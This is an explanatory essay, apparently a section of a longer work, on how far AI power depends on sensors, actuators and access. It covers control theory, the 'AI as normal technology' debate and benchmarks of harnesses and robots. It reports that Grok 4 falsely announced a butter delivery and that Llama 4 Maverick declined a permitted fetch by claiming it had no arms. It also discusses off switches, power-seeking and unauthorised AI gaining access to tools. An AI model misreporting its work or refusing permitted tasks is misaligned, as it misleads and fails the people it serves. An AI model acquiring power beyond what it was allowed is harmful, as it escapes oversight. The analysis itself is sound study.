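Sienicki and Sienicki consider an off switch a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. It works when people can recognise the danger in time, find the machines responsible and turn them off without causing something worse. Those conditions are easy to meet for one model on known hardware, but harder when the activity involves several organisations, or when a hospital has come to depend on the system and has kept no other way of working. Turning off a machine also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, such as when a person has acted on a bad instruction.

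### Intelligence and power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest modern version of the objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI's effect on the world depends on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its intelligence. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, they say that loose talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has made it harder to reason about advanced AI, and that distinguishing capability from power undermines the idea that human labour will become superfluous.

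According to the guide to their essay, published in September 2025 in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, not our biology. Someone brought to the present from the prehistoric savanna couldn't forecast an election, because the skill depends on polls, training and methods that didn't exist then. On this view, AI is another such tool, so advances in AI will often make people more capable too.

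An AI doesn't acquire power just by becoming more capable. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, and users have to learn to work with it. Organisations may then have to change their procedures, and legislatures their laws. Each stage can only happen so fast. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI couldn't escape these limits by redesigning itself, because the limits lie outside it.

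This is a much better argument than Hawking's cat. It allows that an AI may have any number of actuators and says that other people decide which ones, and how quickly. But the guide says that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and it describes its framework as a prescription as much as a prediction. So the limits hold if people maintain them. An agent with a payment card and permission to install software can add to its own body, unlike a thermostat, which can't connect itself to an air conditioner however good its rule becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is possible to control an AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. The Hugging Face break-in counts against the claim that it isn't hard, because it began in a test that the developer itself was running.

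Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an analysis of whether advanced AI might seize control, draws a different lesson from much the same history. Carlsmith attributes Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine to human cognitive abilities, used together with the culture and technology that people inherit and create. He adds that those abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, since the brain is constrained in its number of cells, energy, memory and signaling speed.

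Both sides accept that the brain needed help to build Tokyo. They disagree about what would limit an AI. If the limit is ability, an AI with much more of it could go much further than we have. If the limit is access to tools, money and authority, extra ability will go unused until someone provides them. Ability and access clearly both matter, since a chimpanzee with the password to a power station isn't powerful, and neither is an engineer in a locked cell. They also affect each other, because an engineer is much more likely than a chimpanzee to find a way out of a locked cell. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is sound, but power still depends partly on intelligence.

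*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which criticises the idea of a single general intelligence, offers a different argument against sharply separating what a mind is from what it has. It holds that intelligence belongs to an individual together with its tools, so a model with a search engine is more intelligent than the same model without one. It compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down.

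There is still a difference between tools that help with thinking and tools that help with acting. A notebook helps its owner think, while a bank account lets its owner pay someone to knock down a wall. Some tools do both, such as a system for running programs, which a model can use to check a calculation and then to delete files. But one can ask of each use whether it improved the model's answer or changed something else in the world.

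Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible brain for tasks such as forecasting. They answered that the biology is irrelevant because the fair comparison is with people who have good tools, and that forecasting isn't like chess, where computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. Their prediction about persuasion makes the same point as the example of Hawking's cat, but experiments can test it. Better AI strengthens the human side only as long as the AI that people use is working for them, and in Karnofsky's scenario it isn't.

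### Attackers don't wait for approval

In 2026 the debate turned to risk. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on jobs would be slow, but worried much more than they did about cyberattacks and biological risks. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view more broadly. It argues that the idea of AI as just another tool, controllable without technical breakthroughs, is deeply wrong, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

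In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they had always made two separate arguments. The first is that AI affects jobs slowly because products, organisations and regulators need time. The second is that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

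This matters for the no-hands objection because a hospital's slowness to adopt AI doesn't delay a criminal who uses the same model to attack its computers. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about human attackers, but an AI acting without authorisation wouldn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt it either. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on the need for enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, and they argue that AI has no equivalent. They would rather build up defences throughout society than rely on a single chokepoint.

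Sienicki and Sienicki reply to the objection "AI has no body". They note that some AI systems do have robotic bodies, and that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite two systems from 2023, one in which a language model alternated between reasoning and acting, and another in which a model was trained to choose when to use tools such as a calculator. They add that neither system shows unrestricted autonomy or reliable control of critical infrastructure.

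They also write the gap between intelligence and power as a formula:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η).

P is effective power, c is cognitive capability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is the authority others have delegated, and k is coordination and links with other systems. The symbol η covers the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. In the story of the cat, Hawking has a very high c but, alone in the room, almost no r. A helper at the door raises his r without changing his c.

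Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the function F or assume that raising any one quantity raises the danger, so the formula can't predict anything. It works as a checklist of what to ask about a particular system, and the other quantities still need checking when c is large. Closing one channel can also leave others open. Read-only access to a database stops a model from altering the records, but the model can still give a wrong figure to a clerk who can alter them.

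## How sensors and actuators limit what any mind can control

Sienicki and Sienicki list what power depends on but don't specify how those factors combine. There is an exact answer to the narrower question of how well, at best, a mind with a fixed set of sensors and actuators can hold some part of the world in a chosen state. Since the 1950s, researchers have proved several limits on this kind of control, and none of the proofs depends on how the mind works. The limits are expressed in bits.

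### Uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain or varied something is. For equally likely cases, it is the number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to find the right case, if each question halves the cases that remain. Eight cases take three questions, so they have three bits of entropy. The general formula, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

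where p(x) is the probability of case x and Σ means adding up over all the cases. A fair coin has one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47, because a guess of heads is usually right.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one quantity tells you about another:

I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X,C),

where H(X,C) is the entropy of the two taken together. Suppose a sensor shows only whether the true case is among the first four of eight or the last four. Before the reading there were three bits of uncertainty and afterwards there are two, so the reading is worth one bit. A thermometer stuck at 17 degrees is worth nothing, however many digits it displays. Errors are expensive too. A sensor that answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten gives about 0.53 bits, little more than half of what a perfect one would give.

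### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the oldest of these limits, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Requisite variety is the variety a regulator needs to do its job.

Ashby explains it as a game played on a table of rows and columns. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator then picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. In other words, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator can then repeat an outcome only by switching to a new column for each new row. Once it has used every column it has to go back to one of them, which brings in a new outcome. With nine rows and three columns, at least three outcomes remain. In terms of entropy,

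H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response).

A shock to a round dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, might move it to any of them with equal probability, so the disturbance would have three bits. A regulator is meant to return the dial to 0, but it can only leave the dial alone or turn it back four notches. If the dial lands on 4, 5, 6 or 7, turning it back brings it to 0, 1, 2 or 3, which still leaves four possible positions. Choosing between two responses can remove at most one bit, so no rule for choosing can leave less than two bits, the equivalent of four equally likely positions.

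Now suppose the regulator can turn the dial back by any number of notches from 0 to 7, but its sensor shows only which half the dial is in. It has to turn the dial by the same amount from positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, which leaves four different positions, so the best it can do is four outcomes again. Choosing among the eight responses at random doesn't help, because responses must vary with the disturbance to cancel it. With a sensor that shows the exact position, the same regulator can return the dial to 0 every time.

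| What the sensor shows | Responses available | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position (3 bits) | 2 | 4 |
| Which half (1 bit) | 8 | 4 |
| Which quarter (2 bits) | 8 | 2 |
| Exact position (3 bits) | 8 | 1 |

A regulator's control is limited by the number of situations it can tell apart or the number of responses it can make, whichever is smaller. Six extra responses don't help a regulator that can distinguish only two situations, nor does an excellent sensor help one that can do only two things.

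In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. His ten signallers can send him only 576,000 bits a day, since each sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. He therefore couldn't answer every enemy move even with perfect knowledge of the enemy and exceptional skill.

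Real generals cope because most of those ten million bits make no difference to the battle. It rarely matters which soldier stands on the left. Ashby's law is a fact about how one can arrange a table, so no invention will ever break it, but a real problem may not resemble the table. An umbrella keeps its owner dry in both drizzle and a downpour, which violates Ashby's assumption that one response gives different outcomes under different disturbances. Ashby extended the law to such cases by subtracting a further term for variety that never reaches the outcome, even if the regulator does nothing. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary of his result, calls this buffering. For example, thick walls buffer a house against changes in the weather, leaving less for the thermostat to correct.

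### What a reading is worth

Nobody has to look at the sky for an umbrella to work. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), separated what a controller can achieve without looking from what it gains by looking. Control without a sensor is *open-loop*. A boiler on a timer is an example. Control that depends on a sensor reading is *closed-loop*. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

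Here ΔH_closed is how much entropy a controller with a sensor can remove from a system, and ΔH_open is the most that open-loop control, which uses no sensor, can remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's action C. Each bit the controller learns about the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

The simplest example is equivalent to a switch that may be up or down, which the controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping the switch without looking at it achieves nothing, because its position is as uncertain afterwards as before. A controller that can see the switch flips it only when it is down, so the switch always finishes in the up position. If both positions were equally likely at first, one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty, which is exactly the limit.

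If the controller could also push the switch up from any starting position, it would no longer need to check the switch's position first. An actuator that brings many starting states to the same result can replace a sensor, which is why some jobs need so little sensing. For example, boiling a pan of water kills most of the germs in it without anyone having to identify them.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describes a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, each handling only the cases consistent with a particular sensor reading. Because a reading changes the controller's starting uncertainty, ΔH_open has to be the best open-loop result from any starting uncertainty.

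The faults of sensors and actuators can be measured separately. "Sensor loss" is the uncertainty about the system's state that remains after the sensor's reading. "Control loss" is the uncertainty about the result that remains when the state and the command are known. It can't exceed the entropy of the noise in the actuator. A robot whose wheels slip on a wet floor has some control loss however good its cameras are.

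Touchette and Lloyd call removing entropy a prerequisite for control, but it isn't enough on its own. A thermostat that held every room at exactly 40 degrees would leave no uncertainty about the temperature, but the rooms would be uncomfortable. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that when control goes on for many steps, only new information helps remove entropy, so a second thermometer beside the first adds little.

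### Disturbances that grow

Unlike the dial, which stays where the shock left it until the regulator acts, a broom balanced on someone's palm leans further once it starts to lean. Suppose the error doubles at every step, and the person knows only that the top of the broom is within a range one centimetre wide. After one step the range is two centimetres wide. A one-bit reading of whether the top is in the left or right half cuts the range back to one centimetre, and the person can then move their hand to match.

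One bit per step therefore only just offsets the doubling. It can't also shrink the range or absorb a draught, so containing a disturbance that doubles each step takes more than one bit per step. If the one-bit reading comes only every second step, the range doubles every two steps. After twenty steps it is, on paper, more than ten metres wide, and faster thinking between readings would not change that.

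This is the *data-rate theorem*. For a linear system, in which the errors grow in proportion to their size, the information rate R per step must satisfy

R > Σ log₂ |λ|,

where λ is the factor by which the error grows at each step in a given direction, and the sum covers only the directions in which it grows. An error that triples needs more than 1.58 bits. A system with one error that doubles and another that quadruples needs more than three. Errors that die away by themselves cost nothing. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits more general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

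These rates are tiny by modern standards. Controlling an error that doubles ten times a second requires a little over ten bits a second, and an ordinary video camera sends millions. The theorem is therefore hardly a limit when there is one unstable object in good view. It matters more when the link is very slow or when many errors are growing at once. Even on a fast link, only bits about the error itself count, so no amount of video of the wrong broom would help.

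The theorem also gives only the rate needed to stop errors growing without limit, and most jobs require more than that. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that also covers precision and applies to noisy and nonlinear systems. If the controller were switched off, the system would drift and its entropy would rise. The initial rate of that rise is the least information per second that the controller must have been using.

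One of their examples is a switch that flips at random. If it flips once a second on average, then by their formula, keeping it in the right position 70 per cent of the time requires at least 0.49 bits of information a second, and keeping it there 99 per cent of the time requires at least 6.5. A controller that has to be nearly perfect can therefore need many times more information than one that only has to be right most of the time.

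### Empowerment

These results concern keeping the world as it is. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, instead measures how much an agent can change it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its own later sensor readings. Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry, which here means the largest mutual information between actions and readings that any way of choosing the actions could produce.

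If the actions have no random effects, the calculation is easy. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. Put a robot on an open grid, where it can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and let its sensor show which square it is on. It can produce five different readings, so its empowerment over one step is

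log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

An agent that can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west has 25 possible sequences of moves over two steps. Some sequences end on the same square, such as north then east and east then north, so the agent can reach only 13 squares. This gives it about 3.7 bits of control over its position, below the ceiling of 4.6 bits (two steps times log₂ 5) given by the general rule in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026).

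How much a robot can control depends on its surroundings as well as its motors. In a corner, where walls block two of its moves, the same robot can produce three readings, or about 1.6 bits. Walled in on all sides, it has zero bits, although its wheels still turn. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes the general point that the same actions can have different effects when the outside world changes.

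The sensor also limits empowerment. If the robot on the open grid could see only its column, it could not tell moving north or south from staying put, and its empowerment would again be 1.6 bits. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor determines which parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

This makes empowerment a poor measure of danger, though it is a better measure of how many options an agent has. Someone who posts anonymous letters and never learns what happens to them has no empowerment through the postbox, whatever the readers do. Empowerment also ignores how much an outcome matters. A robot that can choose among five squares scores more than twice as high as a person whose only choice is whether to start a war.

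### What a better mind can add

These limits set the most control a mind can have, but a mind can achieve much less. For example, the regulator with the best body sees the dial's exact position and can turn it by any number of notches. If it turns the dial the right distance in the wrong direction, it leaves four possible outcomes instead of one. A better rule reduces that to one, which is the minimum.

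A better rule for searching can save an enormous amount of time. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. An instrument that checks a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number wouldn't fit across his page. Someone who asks which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, at one question a second, would finish in just over four minutes. In both searches, each answer gives at most one bit of information. But the faster search works only if the body can answer a question about half the universe, a condition Ashby acknowledges with the words "assuming it possible".

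Leighton and colleagues calculated how fast a bacterium could travel towards food for a given rate of information. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles to a new heading and swims again. This "run-and-tumble" method does much worse than the best possible strategy with the same information.

The bacterium's decision rule is only partly to blame for that, because the best strategy also needs a sensor the bacterium doesn't have. Bacteria typically sense only whether the concentration is rising or falling, and can't tell whether they have veered left or right. When information is very scarce, the best strategy for any microbe with this sensor is to reverse direction at well-chosen moments. Some species, including the one that causes cholera, move by reversing. Bacteria are estimated to use around a hundredth of a bit of information per second to navigate, so Leighton and colleagues think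 it plausible that these species have evolved the best strategy their sensors allow.

A better mind can also make do with less sensing, because it only needs to sense what it can't already predict. Suppose the shocks to the dial come in a fixed order. A regulator needs three bits for each shock until it works out the order. After that, it needs no further readings once it knows where in the sequence it is.

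Prediction can't replace a missing response in the same way. The regulator that can only leave the dial alone or turn it back four notches will still leave four possible outcomes, even if it can predict every shock a year in advance. So the no-hands objection is stronger for actuators than for sensors, provided that the actuators stay the same.

### Buying a bigger body

These results are hard to apply to an AI mainly because they hold only for a fixed body, and a mind that can spend money, sign contracts or build machines doesn't have one. Ashby saw this problem and devoted his last chapter, "Amplifying Regulation", to it.

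Suppose someone's mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second, far too fast to correct by hand. A catalogue offers him a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Picking one of the three takes about 1.6 bits of information, which he can easily manage. Once he has picked the stabiliser, it corrects the voltage all year.

In another of Ashby's examples, a water bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between warmer and colder, which is one bit, so the year's corrections total 36,500 bits. If the owner can build a thermostat by making choices worth 1,000 bits, he gets about 36 times as much regulation as he put in.

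Neither purchase breaks the law of requisite variety, because the stabiliser is itself a regulator, with its own sensor and actuator, and the law applies to it too. Ashby compares the buyer to a crane driver, whose push on the handle adds nothing to the lifting power, which comes from coal or oil. He calls this "supplementation", and his plainest example is a boy whose father does the heavy lifting. Ashby thinks the engineer who designs the crane is right that nothing has been amplified, and that the man with a ship to unload is also right that the crane greatly increases what he can do.

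He thought nature had long been using one regulator to build another. Genes can specify only so much behaviour in detail, but they can build a brain that learns much of the rest from its surroundings. The first regulator's capacity doesn't limit the second's, so a proof about an AI's current body may not apply to a body it has later.

This still has limits, though of a different kind. The stabiliser has to be in the catalogue, and somebody has to manufacture it, accept the payment and deliver it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the buyer can't make up for it by thinking harder.

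Amplification also depends on repetition. The thermostat is worth building because the same two corrections are needed thousands of times. Ashby describes twenty men who couldn't keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature by working the controls themselves, but might do it by maintaining two thousand air conditioners. If all the air conditioners broke down on the same day, each in a different way, twenty men would again be too few. This would be less of an obstacle if mechanics could be copied as easily as software.

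Other actions leave the body unchanged but release effects far larger than the signal that triggered them. The limits apply to how finely a controller can choose among outcomes, not to how large those outcomes are. Someone who drops a lit match in a dry forest makes a one-bit choice and may burn thousands of hectares, but can't then decide which trees survive. Signing an order that officials have already prepared is similar, except that the officials then steer what happens. These theorems give good reason to doubt that a mind with a narrow channel to the world could control it in detail, but no reason to doubt that it could cause harm that takes a single action and no control afterwards.

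Ashby's own boldest application of the law runs into this difficulty. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany. Ashby wrote that, by the law, Hitler's control amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", and he left it to the future to test whether that was true. The claim is hard to dispute if it is about how many separate matters one man could personally regulate. But it is useless as a measure of what Hitler was able to bring about, because millions of other people observed and acted for him and did much of the deciding.

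## What happens when the same model is given a different body

The proofs about sensors and actuators set an upper limit on what any mind could do with a particular body, but they don't show how much a real model gains or loses when its body changes. Measuring that requires changing the body and keeping everything else the same. Researchers have come close to this with software, where a new body is just more code. It's harder with robots, and the main robot tests have changed the mind, either alone or along with the body.

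### Commands written for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, on 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A fix counted if the software then passed its tests. In one set-up, the model used an ordinary Linux shell, typing the kind of commands that the softbot Rodney had used thirty years earlier. In the other, it also had a few commands designed for it, which searched files, showed 100 lines at a time and replaced a chosen range of lines. It fixed 11 per cent of the bugs with the shell alone and 18 per cent with the extra commands. Both agents in this comparison had seen a worked example. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain, 10.7 points, over a shell agent that hadn't seen one.

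The shell could already change any file, so the new commands didn't make anything possible that had been impossible before. They made mistakes less likely. To change a few lines through the shell, the model had to rewrite the whole file or use an awkward search-and-replace command, and neither method showed it the result. The new edit command displayed the changed lines and rejected edits that introduced certain errors, such as bad indentation. Yang and colleagues then altered one feature at a time:

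| Interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full set of designed commands | 18.0% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Model keeps everything it has seen | 15.0% |

Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the model tended to look at every match and use up its budget. Seeing the whole file was worse than seeing 100 lines of it. An extra sensor or command can therefore make a real model perform worse, whereas an ideal controller would ignore it if it didn't help. The smaller differences are weak evidence, since three percentage points is only nine bugs. Still, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a similar case from the software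 company Vercel, in which an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent when the number of tools fell from 15 to two.

### Whether the interface still matters

Stronger models might cope with whatever interface they get. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) set out to test this on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants ("scaffold" is another common word for a harness). Some figures in a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), fit this idea. In tests on software bugs, GPT-4o solved between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent. The Claude range combines two versions of the model, so the comparison isn't clean.

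*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) nearly repeats the SWE-agent experiment with current models. It tested three publicly downloadable models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. One harness offered only a shell and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between tasks accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in success, those between models for 2.7 per cent and those between harnesses for 0.3 per cent.

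The harness had more effect on how many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a model used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million for each task it solved with the shell alone, and 1.3 million in one of the richer harnesses. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also describes performance as robust across eight configurations.

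Other comparisons have found much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in a harness built for coding and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent. According to *Mingbird* (2026), the GAIA study found that changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. But these harnesses differ in their instructions and memory as well as their tools, so the gaps don't show how much any one sensor or actuator contributed. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the tool interface by having agents do the same software task through typed commands and through a standard tool protocol. The result was inconclusive, and the rest of the harness made a bigger difference than the interface did.

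The most striking recent gap in scores comes from a difference in how memory is handled. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another, the Provider Adapter, which was also cheaper to run. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and compresses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none".

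OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two changes tripled the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest models therefore don't always depend less on what surrounds them. But the harnesses behind this 37-point gap differ in what the model remembers, not in its sensors or actuators, so the gap isn't evidence about bodies in the strict sense. In the SWE-agent experiment, keeping the full history made GPT-4 Turbo slightly worse.

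### Screens, drawings and a free choice of software

Models that worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard did poorly at first. In the original study of OSWorld, a test on everyday desktop programs, the best agent completed fewer than 12.2 per cent of the tasks, while humans completed 72.4 per cent (cited by Zhu and Cai). Later, *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 scored 40.5 out of 100 when using professional engineering software through a graphical interface.

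Those scores can't measure the rate of progress, because EngiWorld's tasks are more specialised and some of them earn partial credit. The original OSWorld has 369 tasks across nine programs, while its successor has 108 longer tasks across 18. OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra as "the world's best computer use model", but that claim is about its rank and doesn't make scores on the two tests comparable.

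EngiWorld also has tasks that a model does by typing commands, and all seven models that Gao and colleagues tested scored higher on those than on the screen tasks. Opus 5 scored 48.6 with commands and 40.5 with the screen, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 and 2.0. A model that does well with typed commands may therefore be close to useless with a mouse. The two interfaces had different tasks, so neither gap is purely an effect of the interface. But both models were given the same two sets of tasks, and harder screen tasks alone can't easily explain why one model scored eight points lower on the screen and the other 46.

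Gao and colleagues also changed single features while keeping the tasks the same. On tasks that involved building an engineering model from a drawing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.0 when it had to find and open the drawing through the graphical interface and 31.7 when the drawing came with the instructions. Easier sensing clearly helped overall, although the model failed five tasks it had solved before. In another test, agents working by typed commands got a tool for viewing images, including pictures of their own unfinished designs. On tasks with no drawing to copy, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 48.1 to 41.5 with the tool. The pictures couldn't confirm exact depths and angles, and they sometimes led to unnecessary changes.

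One comparison gave agents four engineering problems in two versions. The first version prescribed a sequence of programs and checked the files passed between them, and all 28 attempts failed. The second gave agents a computer with no engineering software, let them install whatever they wanted and checked only the final design, and 13 of 28 attempts succeeded. Easier grading may explain part of the difference, but the agents could clearly reach some of these designs when they were free to choose the software that made up their body. A test that prescribes the tools can therefore underestimate a model that can choose its own.

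### A robot that passes the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) varied the controller instead of the body. At Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, language models and three human operators controlled the same wheeled robot. It had a camera, a map and ready-made software for avoiding obstacles, but no arm. The humans used the same tools through a web page and didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance. The tasks were parts of delivering butter, such as finding a package, working out which bag held the butter or waiting until somebody had taken it from the tray.

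The humans completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent. Since people succeeded with the same wheels and camera, the robot's hardware can't explain most of the gap. Clumsy handling can't explain it either, because the robot had no hand.

Some failures were plainly failures of judgement. In one task, the person who wanted the butter had moved, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Every model failed every time, while the humans always succeeded. In another, the robot had to wait for someone to confirm that they had taken the butter. Grok 4 announced that the butter had been delivered and returned to its charger six seconds later. This was the only task the humans ever failed. They completed it 67 per cent of the time, while the models averaged 10 per cent.

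Other failures came from using the camera and wheels badly. Claude Opus 4.1 spotted the right bag, turned too far while trying to get a better look, overcorrected and gave up, reporting that it was lost. A model that didn't know it was running a wheeled robot tried to drive down stairs. After the researchers told it about the wheels, it began to avoid stairs, but once it approached some to photograph them as a warning and drove off the edge. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes declined to fetch butter, saying it had no arms, although its instructions explained what the robot could do.

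Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training for robots, completed 27 per cent, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the extra training didn't help with everyday judgement, though the two may not have started from the same base model. Each model also had only five attempts at each task, and all of these models are now old.

### The robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much its model Claude helped people use an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with software the team wrote, and finally without anyone steering. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both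 completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Claude's biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot dog and its sensors. The robot offered several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method after reading a false claim, and eventually got a hint from the organisers. Software can't use a camera without receiving its signal, so most of this advantage came from gaining access to an existing body.

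The team with Claude also made the worst mistake. They told their robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the dog in time. Its legs had worked correctly, and a command based on its sensors could have stopped it.

The experiment had only one team on each side and a single day of testing, so it can't reliably measure the size of the effect. The participants also used Claude every day, so the team without it may have felt its loss more than most people would.

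*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a follow-up with the same title as the first experiment, removed most of the human help. Before the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had tried the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken 9 minutes 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. The hardware was much the same as in the first experiment, but the model and the software around it had both changed, so the speed-up shows, if anything, the effect of a newer system rather than what the robot added.

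Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked it, but with poor control. The program the team wrote with Claude had also failed at this point. But people could nudge the ball home with the handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it, so the dog's legs and sensors were good enough. The missing piece was a control loop that could detect where the ball had gone after each nudge, work out how that followed from the last command, and adjust the next one.

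### Connecting a new device

Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*. The standard is meant to make connecting equipment quicker. Anthropic says that laboratories and factories usually take weeks or months to connect their devices, because each device has its own programming interface and specialists have to write software for every combination.

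Each device has a driver, which is software that translates between the device and the computer. The driver accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The owner describes in ordinary language anything that an agent couldn't learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. An agent can also interview the owner for this information. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

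Once connected, the agent sends commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. That is too slow for some jobs, so it can also write a program that runs without it. In one test, Claude repeatedly moved a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood how the movements affected the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The script does the regulating for Claude, as Ashby's voltage stabiliser does for its buyer, but Claude built this regulator itself.

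Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* describes a larger example from the quantum computing company QuEra. Its engineers had spent months on a script that restored a laser to the right frequency. The script took 150 seconds and worked 58 per cent of the time. Four instances of Claude, working overnight, produced one that took six seconds and worked 99.3 per cent of the time in a 700-trial test. The improvement came from a better rule for controlling the laser. The figures come from a partner in the project.

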